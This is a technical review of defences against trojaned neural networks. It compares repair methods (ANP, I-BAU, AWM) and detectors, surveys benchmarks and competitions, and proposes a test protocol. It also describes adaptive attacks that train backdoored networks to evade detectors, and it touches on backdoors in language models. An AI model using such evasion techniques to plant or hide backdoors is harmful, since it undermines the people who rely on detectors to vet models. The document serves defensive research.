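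where $L$ is the average loss on clean pictures. The first term preserves clean accuracy, and the second favours networks that still work after the worst rescaling. ANP then deletes neurons whose mask value is below 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but 11 million weights, which helps explain why a small number of pictures can be enough.

With 500 clean pictures, ANP reduced the ASR to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 points. Ordinary retraining with a large step size removed the trojans almost as well but lowered clean accuracy by 7 points. The six attacks did not include TrojanNN, l0-inv or l2-inv.

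The results depend heavily on $\epsilon$ and the number of steps used to search for the worst rescaling. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, a one-step search left the Blend trigger with an ASR of 0.5%, but a ten-step search left 31.3% because too many neurons then looked suspicious. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, one step left 65.2% and ten steps left 0.9%. A defender can't measure these differences without the trigger, so Wu and Wang suggest choosing the settings on a network trojaned with a known attack, such as BadNets, and reusing them.

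### Unlearning the most damaging pattern

I-BAU, the repair method that Zeng and colleagues compared with Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR, searches for a pattern of pixels instead of a rescaling of neurons. It solves

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le C}\; H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner search finds the single pattern $\delta$ that causes the most errors when added to every clean picture $x_i$. The outer search adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network still gives the correct labels $y_i$. Neither search uses a target class, so the method doesn't need to assume that the attacker has only one.

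The obvious approach is to alternate between the two searches, but the ASR varied widely when Zeng and colleagues ran this 20 times. One reason is that the inner search rarely reaches the worst pattern, so the outer search follows the wrong gradient. I-BAU adds a correction for how the worst pattern moves as the weights change:

$$\nabla_\theta H + \left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta} H\big)^{-1}\nabla^2_{\delta\theta} H$$

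This sum is the implicit hypergradient. For example, with a single weight $\theta = 4$ and a loss of $\theta\delta - \delta^2/2$, the worst $\delta$ is 4, and the gradient for the weight there is also 4. If the inner search stops at $\delta = 2$, the first term gives only 2. The loss is still rising by 2 per unit of $\delta$, and the worst $\delta$ moves one unit for each unit of $\theta$, so the correction adds the missing 2. In a real network the formula is only approximate, and I-BAU estimates the correction with a few rounds of an iterative solver.

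With 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced the ASR of Trojan-SQ, Trojan-WM, l0-inv and l2-inv on CIFAR-10 to between 3.4% and 9.8%, and that of BadNets to 12.3%. Clean accuracy fell by less than two points in each case. Fine-pruning left all of these ASRs above 96%. I-BAU took about seven seconds on average, but the comparison somewhat favours it, because Zeng and colleagues reported its results at the point where its clean accuracy matched the best rival's.

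Computed triggers may be easier to remove, since a search for a damaging pattern is likely to find one that another search produced. In a CIFAR-10 network with seven triggers, the four computed by TrojanNN and by Li and colleagues' attacks ended with ASRs of 6.9% to 11.5%, compared with 18.6% for BadNets. But on road signs, BadNets ended with the lower ASR, at 0.7%, compared with 1.8% to 6.5% for the four computed triggers.

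### Weakening individual weights

Chai and Chen found that ANP had trouble in two situations: when the defender had very few clean pictures, and when the network was small. Deleting a neuron in a convolutional network can remove a whole filter's output, including information that the network needs for ordinary pictures. Their method, adversarial weight masking (AWM), gives every weight its own mask value and minimises

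$$\alpha\,L(x;\, m \circ \theta) + \beta \max_{\|\Delta\|_1 \le \tau} L(x+\Delta;\, m \circ \theta) + \gamma\,\|m\|_1$$

As in I-BAU, the inner search looks for one damaging pattern, here called $\Delta$. But AWM can only shrink weights towards zero, whereas I-BAU can change them in any direction. The last term encourages smaller mask values. (The published pseudocode has the signs of both update steps reversed.)

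Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.8 on a trigger feature and a weight of 0.5 on a useful feature. ANP has to keep or delete the whole neuron, while AWM can reduce the first weight to 0.08 and leave the second unchanged.

The limit $\tau$ caps the total change in pixel values. Chai and Chen set it to 1,000 by default, far above the roughly 115 they measured for the Trojan-WM trigger. A much lower limit could exclude the real trigger, but a very high one lets the search move far from it.

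### One clean picture per class

In the hardest test, each method had only ten CIFAR-10 images, one per class, augmented with random flips and crops. Before repair, the ResNet-18 network had a clean accuracy of about 88% and an ASR of at least 97.9%. Each cell gives the ASR after repair, followed by clean accuracy.

| Trigger | ANP | I-BAU | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 32.83%, 60.4% | 97.33%, 60.2% | 8.98%, 76.5% |
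| Trojan-SQ | 13.88%, 68.3% | 96.27%, 45.4% | 10.68%, 78.3% |
| Trojan-WM | 35.50%, 50.4% | 99.93%, 57.8% | 8.66%, 74.3% |
| l0-inv | 22.46%, 63.4% | 95.81%, 69.3% | 10.18%, 69.9% |
| l2-inv | 76.16%, 67.1% | 89.42%, 63.5% | 10.64%, 76.6% |

Chai and Chen count a removal on CIFAR-10 as successful if the attack success rate falls below 15%. AWM succeeded on all five triggers, ANP only on Trojan-SQ, and I-BAU on none. But even AWM lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 18 points, which is a large loss for a network that may never have had a trojan.

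ANP did much worse on l2-inv than on BadNets but better on Trojan-SQ and l0-inv, so these results don't show that computed triggers are generally harder to remove. The attacks also had different target classes, which may account for some of the differences. ANP's results were erratic too, since it reduced the ASR of l2-inv to 8.9% with 50 pictures but left it at 32% with 500.

Chai and Chen also added AWM's parts to ANP one at a time. With ten pictures, the masking of individual weights alone reduced the ASR of l2-inv from 76.2% to 12.2%. Adding the search for a damaging pattern had little effect on the ASR but raised clean accuracy by 6 to 14 points across the five triggers. The search therefore seems to help AWM mainly by sparing weights that the network needs.

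AWM's success may depend partly on tuning. Chai and Chen's released code for *AWM* includes an example command for ten CIFAR-10 pictures that sets $\tau$ to 100 and $\alpha$ to 0.99, whereas the paper's defaults are 1,000 and 0.9. Different settings could help explain why AWM reduced the ASR of l0-inv to 10.2% with ten pictures but only to 25.7% with 50.

### More clean pictures

With more pictures, I-BAU overtakes ANP. The table gives the ASR on the same ResNet-18 networks.

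| Trigger | ANP, 5,000 pictures | ANP, 100 | I-BAU, 5,000 | I-BAU, 100 | AWM, 5,000 | AWM, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 10.2% | 11.4% | 11.3% | 97.8% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| Trojan-SQ | 10.7% | 7.4% | 9.4% | 93.8% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
| Trojan-WM | 38.5% | 61.6% | 14.3% | 38.8% | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| l0-inv | 15.2% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 70.2% | 11.7% | 12.7% |
| l2-inv | 12.1% | 21.7% | 7.3% | 90.5% | 10.8% | 8.9% |

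With 5,000 pictures, I-BAU and AWM both removed every trojan, and AWM's clean accuracy was between 86.4% and 87.2%, a loss of less than two points. ANP still failed on Trojan-WM and narrowly missed the threshold on l0-inv. (Another table in the paper gives ANP's ASR on Trojan-WM with 100 pictures as 31.6% instead of 61.6%, but it fails either way.)

AWM was less reliable on a small six-layer VGG network. It removed the l0-inv trojan with 5,000 pictures, but with 50 to 500 it left an ASR of 20.5% to 45.4%. A low ASR alone doesn't prove that a repair is good. On the same network, ANP used 50 pictures to reduce the ASR of l2-inv to 0.15%, but clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 47.9%. About a tenth of the stamped pictures really belonged to the target class, so such a low ASR means the repaired network had almost stopped recognising that class, at least on stamped pictures.

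With 100 clean pictures and the same small VGG design, I-BAU's inventors, Zeng and colleagues, reduced the ASR of Trojan-WM to 4%, while Chai and Chen's run of I-BAU left it at 30.3%. Zeng and colleagues may have run the repair for longer, since their clean accuracy ended at 76.9% and Chai and Chen's at 81.0%. They had also stamped 20% of the training pictures, compared with 5% in Chai and Chen's tests.

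Repair reduced clean accuracy less on road signs. With one picture for each of the 43 classes, AWM kept a ResNet-18's clean accuracy between 93.3% and 96.9%, down from about 98.6%. The ASR for the two Trojan triggers was about 7%, twice the level that Chai and Chen count as success. But those triggers' target class is more common than average in this dataset, so a clean network would also exceed that level. The l0 and l2 triggers had a rarer target class, which partly explains why their ASRs fell below 1%.

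An attacker might plant several triggers in the hope that a defence that searches for one pattern at a time would miss some of them. Chai and Chen planted BadNets, Trojan-WM and l2-inv triggers together in a lightweight network. Using ten pictures, AWM reduced each trigger's attack success rate to between 10.3% and 16.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 71.8%.

### Would repair work on the published attacks?

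Both groups planted all these triggers by poisoning the training data, so the results are for borrowed triggers rather than the published attacks. One experiment suggests why this could matter. Chai and Chen used the Trojan-SQ square to make a small VGG network assign each road sign to the next class, then applied AWM to one layer at a time. With 100 clean pictures, masking only the first convolutional layer reduced the ASR to 3.3%, while masking only the sixth left it at 60.2%. (The text names CIFAR-10, but the figures match the road-sign network.)

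TrojanNN doesn't change the layers before its anchor neuron. Masks in those layers could still stop the trigger from exciting the neuron, but they would have to weaken features the network learned in its original training, which might reduce accuracy more. ANP has a similar problem if the anchor neuron also helps to recognise ordinary pictures. But the defender could concentrate on the later layers, where TrojanNN made its changes. Only a test on networks altered by the original method would show which effect is stronger.

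### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2025 paper *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* argues that ANP and similar methods often select the wrong neurons. Without pictures stamped with the trigger, these methods cannot measure how much it changes each neuron's activation, and the measures they use instead often match the true values poorly. This may help explain ANP's erratic results, but the argument applies equally to hand-chosen and computed triggers.

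The method proposed in that paper goes back to identifying the target class first. For each class $k$, it finds the smallest change $s$ to the features entering the last layer that moves every clean picture into that class:

$$\min_s \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad (w_k - w_j)\cdot(s + z_i) \ge 0 \;\text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne k$$

Here $z_i$ holds the features of picture $i$, and $w_k$ and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights for two classes. If $w_k - w_j$ is (3, 4) and the worst picture falls short by 10, the smallest change is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. A class that needs an unusually short change is probably the target, and the defender retrains the network to give correct answers despite that change. The paper reports that this removed trojans more effectively than existing methods on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs,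 while keeping clean accuracy high.

Work from 2026 applies repair to larger models that handle text. The method in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) takes about 50 seconds to repair the weights of a model that reads both pictures and text, and does so before anyone uses the model. Two defences that instead intervene on each query left ASRs of 11.7% and 50% on one of the attacks tested. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, argue that existing repairs for language models also change the answers to harmless prompts. Their method changes these answers less than the other defences they tested do, but the defender must know the trigger first and so again depends on a detector.

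## Why a detector's test set must include these trojans

Detectors rely on assumptions about how a trojan works. Neural Cleanse needs one small pattern that makes the network classify images from every other class as the target class. ABS needs a single neuron that can make the network output the target class, and activation clustering needs the poisoned training set. A typical BadNets network satisfies all of these conditions, so testing a detector only on such networks doesn't show whether it would work when one of the conditions fails.

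### Which attack breaks which assumption

The table pairs common assumptions with attacks that violate them.

| Assumption | Detectors that rely on it | Attack that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| One small pattern works on all other classes, and few classes are targets | Neural Cleanse, TABOR | A trigger for one class only, or a trigger for every class |
| The trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels | Neural Cleanse, TABOR | WaNet, the input-aware attack |
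| Gradients on clean pictures point toward the trigger | Neural Cleanse, NeuronInspect | TrojanNet |
| One neuron controls the trojan | ABS | A trigger made of two shapes that must appear together |
| The target's weights in the last layer are unusually high | The test by Fields and colleagues | Retraining with a penalty on the difference |
| The trigger adds high frequencies | The detector by Zeng and colleagues | Their smooth trigger |
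| The defender has the poisoned training set | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | TrojanNN |

TrojanNN appears only once, and the l2 and l0 attacks don't appear at all. Neural Cleanse flagged the right class for the l2 trigger, even though a search for small patches should have missed it. A frequency detector found computed triggers more easily than a BadNets square.

A detector's test set should include these trojans, even if they are no harder to detect, because results on them are hard to predict from results on BadNets. On CIFAR-10, for example, repair with TABOR removed the BadNets patch but left the TrojanNN watermark working on about half of the stamped pictures.

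A detector can miss every trojan of one type and still have a high average score if the test set contains few of that type. For example, if 95 of 100 trojaned networks have BadNets patches and five have TrojanNN triggers, a detector that catches every patch but misses every TrojanNN trigger scores 95%.

### What 183 papers tested

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers test defences against trojans. It covers 181 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI. It also includes STRIP and fine-pruning, which appeared elsewhere but are among the defences that later papers most often use for comparison. The survey leaves out journals and ended before the last of the 2025 conferences.

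Most papers tested between one and five attacks, most commonly BadNets and Blend. The triggers were usually visible, and the attacker usually changed the labels of the stamped pictures. Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden, about 5% reported how long the defence took to run, and most didn't discuss what the defence does to a clean network. Abad and colleagues date SIG, the newest of the five most common attacks, to 2021, but they cite Fields and colleagues' paper on the last-layer test for it, so the attack may be older.

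Some of the survey's claims about its own data conflict. Its introduction says researchers almost never test a defence against an attacker who knows about it, but its count is about 58% of papers. The survey also gives 73% both as the share of defences tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and as the share tested only on those datasets.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with four network architectures, 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers) and five attacks: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. None of the five attacks computes a trigger to excite an anchor neuron. The closest is AdvDoor, whose trigger is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern computed to fool a network on many pictures. Narcissus leaves the labels of its poisoned pictures correct, so checking labels does not expose them.

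In one experiment, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten networks and ran Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and the newer detector BAN on them. The detectors generally found successful BadNets and AdvDoor trojans but missed Narcissus. The AdvDoor result is further evidence that computing a trigger doesn't by itself hide a trojan. They mention no clean networks in this experiment, so it provides no false-positive rate.

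The repair results do include clean networks. With default settings, I-BAU reduced the average accuracy of clean CIFAR-100 networks from about 80% to 39.6%, and that of clean ImageNet networks from about 69% to 1.2%. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that default settings probably make some defences look worse than they are, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't easily choose better settings. Metasift, the only defence that worked well on ImageNet, looks for a clean subset of the training data, so it can't help someone who has only the finished network.

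Abad and colleagues also repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, and for more than half of the defences the attack success rate varied widely from run to run. A single run could therefore make a defence look much better or worse than it usually is.

### TrojanNN in shared test collections

Pang and colleagues built TrojanZoo to run many attacks against many defences under the same conditions. Its 2022 version has eight attacks. They include TrojanNN, the add-on module TrojanNet, and IMC, the attack from *A Tale of Evil Twins* that adjusts the trigger and the weights together, but not the l2 and l0 attacks. For each attack, the table gives the target class's average anomaly index over ten networks. Values above 2 normally count as suspicious.

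| Detector | BadNets | TrojanNN | TrojanNet | IMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 3.08 | 2.69 | 0.04 | 1.66 |
| TABOR | 3.26 | 2.49 | 0.89 | 1.89 |
| ABS | 3.02 | 4.16 | Not given | 3.15 |
| NeuronInspect | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| DeepInspect | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Four of the five detectors gave TrojanNN a lower anomaly index than BadNets, and the fifth, ABS, gave it a higher one. For Neural Cleanse and TABOR, the difference is no larger than the usual variation between networks. Pang and colleagues' table has no values for clean networks, although its caption lists them, so a high index could partly reflect a detector that gives every network a high value.

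Their version of TrojanNN excites two neurons in the second-to-last layer and then retrains the network much as BadNets does, so the results cover the computed trigger but not retraining on substitute pictures.

STRIP's detection rate can depend greatly on how it is tested. In tests by Pang and colleagues, with false alarms fixed at 5%, it caught 7% of the pictures with BadNets triggers, 13% of those with TrojanNN triggers and 99% of those with IMC triggers. In the original tests by Gao and colleagues, it missed almost no triggered pictures. Pang and colleagues used triggers of three by three pixels by default, which may explain part of the difference.

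BackdoorBench, a newer collection, includes TrojanNN, but its version may be trained on real pictures. Abad and colleagues consider BackdoorBench too narrow a test of defences because it compares only 12 of them, under a limited range of assumptions about the attacker. The trojaned image classifiers in the TrojAI competition learned triggers such as coloured polygons and photo filters from poisoned data. A developer who relies on these collections may therefore have to add the l2 and l0 attacks separately, and should check how BackdoorBench plants a TrojanNN trigger before treating the result as a test of the 2018 attack.

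### Attackers who train against the detector

An adaptive attacker knows which detector the defender uses and trains the network to get past it. Pang and colleagues adapted IMC to STRIP by retraining the network on pictures that had a nearly transparent trigger but kept their correct labels. STRIP blends each input with other pictures, which makes the trigger fainter, so after this retraining the trigger stops working in the blends. With a six-by-six-pixel trigger, this reduced STRIP's detection rate on triggered pictures by more than 85 percentage points.

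*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks et al., 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which some teams built trojans and others tried to detect them. The builders received clean MNIST networks and a list of triggers and target classes, and had to submit 200 trojaned networks, each with an ASR above 97%. The organisers ran three detectors, including MNTD, on each team's networks and scored the team by the highest AUC that any detector reached. That AUC was 0.941 for ordinary trojans, 0.739 for the organisers' own method, which keeps a trojaned network similar to clean ones, and 0.493 for the winning team, so none of the three detectors did better than guessing on the winning networks.

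For the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to make 500 trojaned networks, mixed them with 500 clean ones, and then invited new detectors.

| Detector | AUC in the final round |
|---|---|
| ABS | 0.490 |
| MNTD | 0.498 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.603 |
| Third-placed team | 0.997 |
| Two leading teams | 1.000 |

Two of the published detectors failed completely on these trojans, but the best new detectors separated the trojaned networks perfectly from clean ones. The failure of existing methods to detect a trojan is therefore weak evidence that it is undetectable.

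The perfect scores may also overstate how well the detectors recognise trojans. In the main detection contest, teams could learn from labelled networks that the organisers had made in the same way as the test networks, but a defender facing a new attack has no such examples. The organisers also made the trojaned networks by training clean ones further, and they don't mention further training for the clean networks in the test, so a detector could have recognised the extra training instead of the trojan. Finding the trigger was much harder than detecting that there was one. In a separate contest to locate the patch, the area shared by the best team's prediction and the real patch averaged only 28.4% of the total area they covered.

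Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Game of Trojans*, let the attacker and the detector take turns. The detector is a classifier like MNTD, and the two sides pull in opposite directions on

$$\min_{\theta_T}\max_{\theta_D}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-h(z_T))\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log h(z_C)\big] + L(\theta_T)$$

Here $z_T$ and $z_C$ are the outputs of trojaned and clean networks on random inputs, and $h$ is the detector's estimate of the probability that an output came from a clean network. Training adjusts the detector's weights $\theta_D$ to increase the expression, and the attacker adjusts the trojaned network's weights $\theta_T$ to reduce it. The last term, $L$, is the attacker's error on clean and stamped pictures. If $h$ is 0.1 for a trojaned network, the first term is $\log 0.9$, or −0.11. If the attacker changes the network until $h$ is 0.9, the term falls to −2.30.

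Sahabandu and colleagues prove that at the ideal solution, trojaned and clean networks have the same distribution of outputs, so the detector can only guess. Their experiments stopped after 20 rounds. The table gives MNTD's AUC on networks with patch triggers.

| Dataset | Ordinary trojan | Adaptive trojan, original detector | Adaptive trojan, detector retrained last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.998 | 0 | 0.623 |
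| CIFAR-10 | 0.978 | 0 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.986 | 0.156 | 0.781 |

An AUC of 0 does not match the proof's prediction, because reversing the detector's answers would have separated the networks perfectly. The attacker had fooled one particular detector without making the networks indistinguishable, which is why retraining the detector helped so much. On CIFAR-100, the attack also lowered clean accuracy from 48.3% to 44.7% and the ASR from 99.9% to 94.1%.

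The paper also claims success against Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR, but the two trojans compared in those tests had different kinds of targets. The adaptive trojan shifted each stamped picture to the next class, while the ordinary trojan used a single target. Neural Cleanse and TABOR look for a single unusual target, so this difference alone could explain much of the drop in their scores.

### Are these triggers too old?

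Developers have some reason to focus on attacks newer than TrojanNN, which dates from 2018, and the l2 and l0 attacks, which date from 2019. In the FeatureRE tests by Wang and colleagues, for example, ABS did much worse on the newer input-aware attack than on patches. A developer who could run only one attack would learn more about the worst case from a recent one, or from one trained against the detector.

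A defence that stops a newer attack may still fail on an older one. Abad and colleagues found that some defences struggled with attacks that seemed too simple to challenge them. One defence, which looks for incompatible groups of training images, left the BadNets attack with a success rate of 93.8% on CIFAR-100.

All five attacks in their experiments also work by poisoning training data, so none represents an attacker who starts from a finished network, as in TrojanNN. Attacks from 2026 by Eggen and colleagues and by Choudhary and colleagues still compute a trigger from internal activations.

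The objection is stronger if it applies to image classifiers in general. Reese and colleagues found that detection techniques that work on images often fail on language, and that teams needed a lot of work to move between the two. So even a thorough test on images supports claims only about image classifiers.

### A test protocol

Pang and colleagues recommend testing against attacks in order of difficulty, starting with a fixed trigger, then a partly optimised one such as TrojanNN's, then a trigger optimised together with the weights, and finally an attack adapted to the defence. Abad and colleagues also recommend repeating runs and reporting running times and results on clean networks. The protocol below combines their advice with controls for the problems described above. It begins with 12 sets of trojaned networks, all with the same architecture and dataset.

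| Trojans | Sets | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 1 | The baseline |
| BadNets patch for one class only, and a patch for every class | 2 | Reliance on a single target that works on all classes |
| TrojanNN square and watermark, as published | 2 | Later layers retrained on computed pictures |
| The same two triggers, planted by poisoning real data | 2 | Whether the trigger or the planting method matters |
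| l2-inv and l0-inv, computed for each network | 2 | Faint triggers and triggers with few pixels |
| Weights edited by hand | 1 | A trojan planted without retraining |
| WaNet | 1 | A trigger with no fixed pixel pattern |
| Narcissus | 1 | Poisoned pictures with correct labels |

The test then has five steps:

1. Make 50 networks for each set, and report their ASR and clean accuracy before running the detector. Some attacks simply fail to take hold. In Abad and colleagues' ImageNet networks, AdvDoor had an ASR below 0.1% without any defence.
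2. Hold out whole families of attacks. Choose the detector's settings on some families, score it on the others, and then rotate them. TrojanNN networks made in different ways belong to the same family, so none of them should help to tune a detector that the developer will score on TrojanNN.
3. Train 300 clean networks in the same ways as the trojaned ones. To match TrojanNN, for example, retrain the later layers of a clean network on the same substitute pictures with correct labels and no trigger. Include some networks with what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass.
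4. Set the threshold on a separate group of clean networks, then report the false-positive rate and the share of trojans caught in each set. Repeat the detector's random steps several times and report the spread.
5. Give an attacker the detector's code and let them train against it, starting from both BadNets and TrojanNN. Then let the defender retrain or adjust the detector, and test it on new networks from the same attacker. Report the attack's ASR and clean accuracy alongside the detection rate at each stage.

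The number of clean networks in the test set matters because most networks that people download are probably clean. If one in 100 has a trojan, a detector that catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean networks will raise about five false alarms for every trojan it catches. A test with 20 clean networks is too small to show that the false-positive rate is as low as 5%. If the detector flags none of the 20, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300 clean networks and no false alarms, that upper limit is 1%.

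The protocol needs 900 networks before the adaptive attack, plus those used to set the threshold. Mazeika and colleagues trained 8,000 small networks for their competition, so this is feasible for digits, road signs or CIFAR-10. Training that many face-recognition networks with 2,622 classes would take far too much compute. For that task, the networks that Liu and colleagues released are still the most direct test of the published attack.
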